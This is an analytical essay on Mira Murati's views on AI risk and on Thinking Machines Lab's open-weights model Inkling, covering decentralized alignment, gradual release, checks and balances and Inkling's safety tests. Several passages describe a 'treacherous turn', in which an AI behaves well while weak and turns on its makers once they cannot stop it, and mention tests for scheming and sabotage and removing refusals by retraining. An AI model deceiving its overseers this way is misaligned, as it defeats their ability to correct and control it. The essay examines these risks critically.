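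The best answer is to give the woman her own model, which could spot the fraudulent letter and negotiate with the agency. Gwern wants personal models to screen such messages, and the lab's essay mentions individuals as well as organisations. But she would need a model about as good as the agency's, and the agency can pay more. The only Tinker customer Ghaffary names is Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund.

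Owning a model doesn't by itself make it reliable. The charity's model might invent a legal right that the woman doesn't have. Gwern concedes that personal models "cannot solve larger AI alignment problems", although he thinks it is easier to train a model to copy one person who is available to answer questions. He also mentions evidence that fine-tuning a model only to be helpful can cause unintended misbehavior. Murati's lesson from DALL·E, that every change needs an audit, would apply to every owner. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it, which a debt charity can't do.

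Having many models changes how failures are distributed. If 1,000 models each have an independent 1% chance of going seriously wrong, about ten will fail, and the chance that at least one fails is over 99.99%. If everyone uses one model with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that nothing fails and a 1% chance that everything does. The average number of failures is ten in both cases. Many models are better if failures stay local and people can correct them, and worse if a single failure could do enormous damage. Models fine-tuned from Inkling would not be independent, since they start from the same weights and may share hidden faults.

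The lab acknowledges that the power to shape a model is "also the power to shape it for ill". It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technology's useful and harmful sides are so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". The lab concludes that safety requires continual judgement, and says it is pursuing research on safer models "without taking away ownership". Von Neumann's point is a good reply to anyone who wants to permit only harmless AI, but it doesn't help with the fraud ring, because once the ring has the weights, it decides how to use them. The research would have to produce a model that resists harmful retraining but accepts every other kind, and the essay does not describe how to build one.

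### One published set of values

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took nearly the opposite approach in *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026. It wrote down the values it wants Claude to have, explained its reasons, and uses the document in training. A few firm rules cover the most dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical values, because training may have given it bad values by mistake.

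Anthropic chose one of Claude's values as a safeguard against unreliability. Decentralized alignment has no equivalent, since an owner who finds oversight inconvenient can fine-tune it away. But the lab's objection about capture applies fully to Anthropic. Publishing the reasons for Claude's values lets outsiders argue with them, which is better than leaving the values to unpublished instructions for contractors, but it gives outsiders no vote, and anyone who took control of the company could rewrite the document.

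Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who works on AI safety, is just as worried about concentrated power. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), he identifies the biggest practical obstacle to the plan of Murati's company, though he was not replying to her. The hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted to take computing away from large institutions succeeded because computers became small and cheap. Drago and Laine use the personal computer as a precedent for spreading AI. Barak points out that AI is going the other way, because more intelligence has so far required more computing power, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford the largest systems may capture most of the benefits.

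Inkling is a partial answer, since it lets people start from a model they could never have afforded to train. This works only if somebody keeps paying for such models and giving them away, and if a model below the frontier is good enough to compete.

Barak agrees with the lab that developers have to build the distribution of power into the technology from the start, and he does not conclude that central control is inevitable or that safety justifies it. But he relies mainly on legislators, institutions and checks and balances, and writes that a model's personality is "never a substitute for our democratic process". Murati said something similar in June 2026, when she told Chang that "morality is not everything" and called for checks and balances because even well-meaning people make mistakes. In 2023 she had wanted government regulators to be "very involved". Her company's essay proposes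 no law or public institution. It promises stronger models, tools for customizing them, better interfaces and published research. None of these would give the woman with the missed payments a say in how the agency's model treats her, but a consumer-protection law could.

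## What she has said about catastrophic risk

If a debt-collection agency's model cheats a customer, a court can order the agency to repay her. Nothing could undo a catastrophe, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Murati has said since 2023 that AI might cause one, but she has not always had the same danger in mind. Her statements cover four:

- Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon.
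- Loss of control means that an AI acts on goals of its own and people can no longer correct it.
- Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to dominate everyone else.
- People become economically unnecessary if AI does most of the work, which is Drago and Laine's worry.

A safeguard against concentrated power, such as spreading AI widely, can make misuse worse.

### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

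Murati explained loss of control most clearly in June 2023, in the Bloomberg interview where she imagined AI as a reliable tool. When Emily Chang asked whether the people who talked about human extinction were wrong, Murati replied that there was "certainly a risk" of it (The Circuit, *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT*, 2023). She said AI systems able to set their own goals might decide that those goals conflict with ours and that they "do not benefit from having us around". She did not explain how an AI would get the means to act on that decision. She also thought the events of the previous few months had not changed the risk, and she wanted more attention on problems people already had, such as models that make things up.

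In October 2023, she told Robison and Lev-Ram that there was "some small chance" of the end of civilization, which made it "very much worth thinking about". "Small" could mean one in ten or one in ten thousand, and those would justify very different precautions.

In the same interview she divided misuse into "normal" misuse and "a treacherous turn of these AI systems". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI behaves well while it is weak, because that serves its purposes, and turns on people once they can't stop it. This is loss of control rather than misuse, since nobody is using the system when it turns. Murati immediately turned to international politics and compared AI to nuclear weapons, so she may also have been thinking of hostile states. The distinction matters because a treaty that binds governments wouldn't bind an AI that has deceived its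 makers.

The following year she talked more about persuasion. In *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024), published that July by On With Kara Swisher, she said that something as powerful as AI always brings "the potential for some catastrophic risk". Asked what worried her most, she said the biggest risk was that people would misunderstand the technology. She then said that AI could persuade people very strongly, and that using it "to control society" would be "incredibly scary". A government that ran the most popular chatbot could do this without any AI rebelling, so persuasion is a route to concentrated power as well as a form of misuse.

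By June 2026, concentrated power had become her main theme, so she called for checks and balances. The Next Web reports that she also warned more than once that the future would be worse if people gave up control too soon. In an essay the next month, Thinking Machines Lab named three of the four dangers: captured power, institutions that no longer need people, and misuse. It did not discuss the fourth, an AI that turns against its owners, which Murati had explained in two sentences three years earlier.

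| Statement | Dangers named | Mechanism | Probability | Threshold for stopping | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati, June 2023 | Loss of control, misuse | An AI's own goals conflict with ours | None | None | Gradual release, audits, regulation |
| Murati, October 2023 | Misuse, loss of control | Treacherous turn, named but not explained | "Small chance" | None | Testing, regulation, alignment research |
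| Murati, July 2024 | Misuse, concentration of power | Mass persuasion | None | Only OpenAI's framework | Gradual release, shared responsibility |
| Murati, June 2026 | Concentration of power, loss of control | Well-meaning leaders err unchecked; people let go too soon | None | None | Checks and balances, transparency, people in the loop |
| Company essay, July 2026 | Concentration of power, people unnecessary, misuse | Powerful institutions stop needing people | None | None | Many AIs with many owners |

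The framework in the 2024 row is OpenAI's preparedness framework, which Murati mentioned to Swisher. OpenAI published it in December 2023, and it set levels of risk above which the company would not release a model or develop it further. Murati therefore worked under a stopping rule at OpenAI, although she didn't describe one in her own words in any of these interviews.

### Learning from gradual release

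While she was at OpenAI, Murati's usual answer to these dangers was to release AI gradually and learn from what happened. In February 2023 she told TIME that companies like OpenAI should bring AI into the public consciousness "in a way that's controlled and responsible" (quoted in The CEO Magazine). She gave her reasoning in June, saying that if people could not manage the risks of AI "while the stakes are low", they "wouldn't have much hope" when things became more complex.

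She described the method to Swisher as "iterative deployment". OpenAI first gives a new system to a small group, including red-teamers, who are experts at finding its weaknesses. It fixes what they find and lets more people in once it is confident about the difficult cases. Sometimes it stops at the first stage. In 2022 OpenAI built Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a 15-second recording, and in mid-2024 it was still allowing only very limited use.

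ChatGPT is good evidence that testing in private is not enough. Murati told Robison and Lev-Ram that all of OpenAI's preparations for the launch became "completely irrelevant" within a few hours. The surprise was not catastrophic because the ChatGPT of 2022 was too weak to do enormous damage. A company that is equally surprised by a model able to design a pathogen may not have a chance to use what it learns.

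A treacherous turn would defeat gradual release. An AI that was waiting for a chance to turn on its developers would behave well at every early stage, and each success would make them more willing to give it power. Gradual release shows how a system behaves while people can still correct it, but the system may behave differently once they can't.

Swisher raised a version of this worry with Murati, citing the saying that whoever invents the ship invents the shipwreck and suggesting that AI could do worse. Murati disagreed. "Engineering is risk," she said, and people manage it with responsibility, as they do with cities and bridges. But a bridge collapse does limited damage and leaves people alive to investigate it, and engineers can calculate in advance how much weight a bridge will bear. Earlier in the same conversation, Murati had described less understanding of AI than a city would require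 before opening a bridge. She said of the way intelligence emerges in training, "We don't know exactly how this works, but we know that it works."

Public release also leaves less time for learning, because it spurs competitors. Murati called acceleration "a significant risk" in June 2023 and agreed in October that the downside of the competition ChatGPT had set off was "a race to the bottom on safety". She nevertheless rejected the six-month pause that Elon Musk and others had called for in an open letter. She told The Circuit that safety could not be "reduced to a parameter set by a letter" and asked which countries would comply. She thought holding back the pursuit of knowledge would be a mistake even if it were possible. Her question about compliance is a good objection to asking everyone to stop at once, but a company can still decide for itself, before it trains a model, which test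 results would make it stop.

When Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Murati disagreed on the podcast On With Kara Swisher. She said that Leike's team was only one of several working on safety, that people wrongly treat safety and capability as separate, and that OpenAI had deployed its models very safely.

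She had a point when she told Chang that a smarter model is easier to guide because it can follow an instruction in plain language. However, a model that understands an instruction may still not obey it, and one that was planning a treacherous turn would follow instructions perfectly until it no longer had to. Her appeal to the track record is weaker, because those models were not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI had also disbanded the superalignment team by then. When asked about the threat to civilization in October 2023, Murati had cited that team, with "a ton of compute power", as evidence that the company took the threat seriously.

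Gradual release remains a sensible way to deal with misuse, provided the company can withdraw the model, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

### Checks and balances after the board crisis

In 2023, when Chang asked about a federal agency like the one that approves drugs, Murati said that "some sort of trusted authority" to audit AI systems against agreed principles would be very helpful. Three years later she wanted people to judge for themselves, without a "stamp of approval". The two answers are compatible, since an auditor could publish its findings and leave the decision to users, but she had clearly come to trust users more and authorities less.

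The board crisis at OpenAI probably contributed to it. The board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to be candid, according to Fortune (2024). It had asked Murati for feedback on him, which she gave and still stands by. In June 2024 she complained that the board "didn't have accountability to anybody but themselves" (Kopytoff, 2024). In 2026 she told Chang that the directors had had no transition plan, and that OpenAI would quite likely have "imploded" if she had not acted (*Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*).

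It was reasonable to conclude from this that neither one chief executive nor a few unaccountable directors should have the last word. But the board was a check on the chief executive, and it gave way within five days, partly because Murati opposed it. The board might have survived if it had been more open and had a proper plan. Even so, any check that can stop an AI company has to be strong enough to withstand the resistance it will meet from staff and investors who stand to lose a great deal of money. When Murati called for checks and balances in 2026, she did not say who should have the power to stop a company, or on what grounds.

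Letting people judge for themselves works when they bear the consequences of their own choices. A bookkeeper can decide whether Inkling is good enough for her accounts, but her good judgement won't protect her from a stranger who uses a copy to make nerve gas. If a billion people use AI and one in ten million of them wants to kill on a large scale, that is 100 people, and they are no less dangerous if everyone else chooses wisely. Governments license explosives for this reason, and an authority that inspects the most capable models would do much the same job.

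### The charge of vagueness

The press noticed how little Murati committed to in her June 2026 interview. *Mira Murati steps back into the spotlight, carefully* (2026) describes the interview as a way to remind the market that her company exists "and not much more". The Next Web pointed out that she did not say whether her position could survive in a market that rewards speed and scale over caution.

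Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, made a more substantial criticism of the company's essay in July 2026. He saw some advantages in customization and hoped the approach was better than he thought, but he feared the essay was "largely wishful and insufficiently bitter lesson pilled or ASI pilled". "Pilled" is internet slang for having accepted an idea and its consequences. The bitter lesson is Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power overtake human expertise, and ASI is artificial superintelligence. Mowshowitz meant that the lab overestimates how long AI will need people's knowledge and has not faced what would happen to its plan if AI became far more capable than people. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, was more positive about the essay in a series of posts.

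Mowshowitz did not spell out his objection to the essay, but he made an argument in the same newsletter that could support it. He was replying to the writer Jason Crawford, who doubted that AI companies would capture all the value AI creates, since the makers of engines and the electricity companies had not done so. Mowshowitz agreed for as long as AI is an ordinary tool. For sufficiently advanced AI, he distinguished two cases:

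1. If only a few companies have it, they or the AIs themselves can outcompete almost anyone at almost anything.
2. If it is cheap and everyone has it, anyone who wants to compete outside a few niches has to hand nearly all decisions to AI. People soon stop mattering to what happens, and probably don't survive for long.

Thinking Machines is trying to prevent the first case by giving many people strong models of their own, which would lead to the second. Suppose two competing shops each own an excellent AI. One shopkeeper reviews its decisions every evening, while the other lets it act immediately. If the AIs make better decisions than the shopkeepers, the second shop will have lower prices and fuller shelves, and the first will have to do the same or close. Both shopkeepers will then have given up control, even though they own their models and neither AI has disobeyed anyone.

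The lab's best reply is that this is factually wrong. It wrote in the essay that the supposed trade-off between participation and capability is a technical problem, and that AI can be "more capable because it encourages human participation". If so, the shopkeeper who reviews the decisions will win. That may well be true now, but it will be hard to keep true, because the experiments on human–AI teams found that adding a person made results worse when the AI alone did better than the person alone.

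A law could also require both shops to keep a person in charge, just as limits on drivers' hours apply to every haulage firm. Mowshowitz's argument doesn't rule this out, but such a law would have to come from public institutions, and the essay has no proposals about them. Mowshowitz's argument also doesn't show that people who have stopped mattering would die. That would happen only if the AIs or their owners took what people need to live, or neglected them badly enough.

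*Mira Murati on AI safety* quotes Murati's hope of keeping people in the loop "for as long as we can". That hope faces the same problem, because the shopkeeper who reviews her AI's decisions can keep doing so only until her rival undercuts her.

### Inkling's safety tests

The charge of vagueness applies much less to the company's work on misuse. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published around August 2026, explains the company's approach and states plainly that releasing weights is irreversible. The company had tested Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in three ways. Its own staff checked for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and for compliance with harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organizations also tested the models, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, staff fine-tuned versions of both models to comply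 with harmful requests, to see what a criminal could get out of them.

The retraining test is the most important, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the retrained versions were no more useful for making weapons or for hacking than open models that people could already download. It also gives Inkling 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a test of how well models withstand attempts to get dangerous help. Inkling's score was the highest of the six open models in the comparison, though Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. The company warns that refusals are not a lasting safeguard in an open model.

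On loss of control, the company concluded that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities". Inkling is therefore probably too weak to be a threat, but that is little evidence of how a stronger model trained the same way would behave. The card has no scores for deception or sabotage, and Willison found it much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

The comparison with other open models also has a flaw. Suppose each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, and each developer correctly says that the difference is small. After 15 releases, capability has doubled, though no single release looked dangerous. Thinking Machines seems aware of the problem, writing that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient" and that its approach must change as its models approach the frontier. That could happen soon, since Axios reported in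 July that more powerful successors to Inkling were already in training.

The company proposes to widen access to those models in stages. It might begin with a limited group who can use the model but not download it, then open monitored access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Fine-tuning through Tinker comes in between, because the company can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. Security teams would get early access to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. This is Murati's gradual release again, except that the last stage may never come. The company's own staff would decide when a model is safe enough, which looks a lot like a stamp of approval.

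The company is also investigating whether it can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents. Early research suggests that developers can remove those documents from the training data without harming the model's other abilities. If this works, an attacker who retrained the model to obey would still have to supply the missing knowledge. But the company concedes that a very capable model might work it out again. The method would also do little against the mass persuasion that Murati feared in 2024, because that depends on ordinary skill with language.

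The company lists what should make it pause a release among its open questions, and promises a more detailed framework with "stop conditions". It planned to publish the weights of Inkling 2 Small a week after launching the model. A week is enough to finish a set of tests, but it gives defenders very little time to learn from how people misuse the model before anyone can download and keep it.
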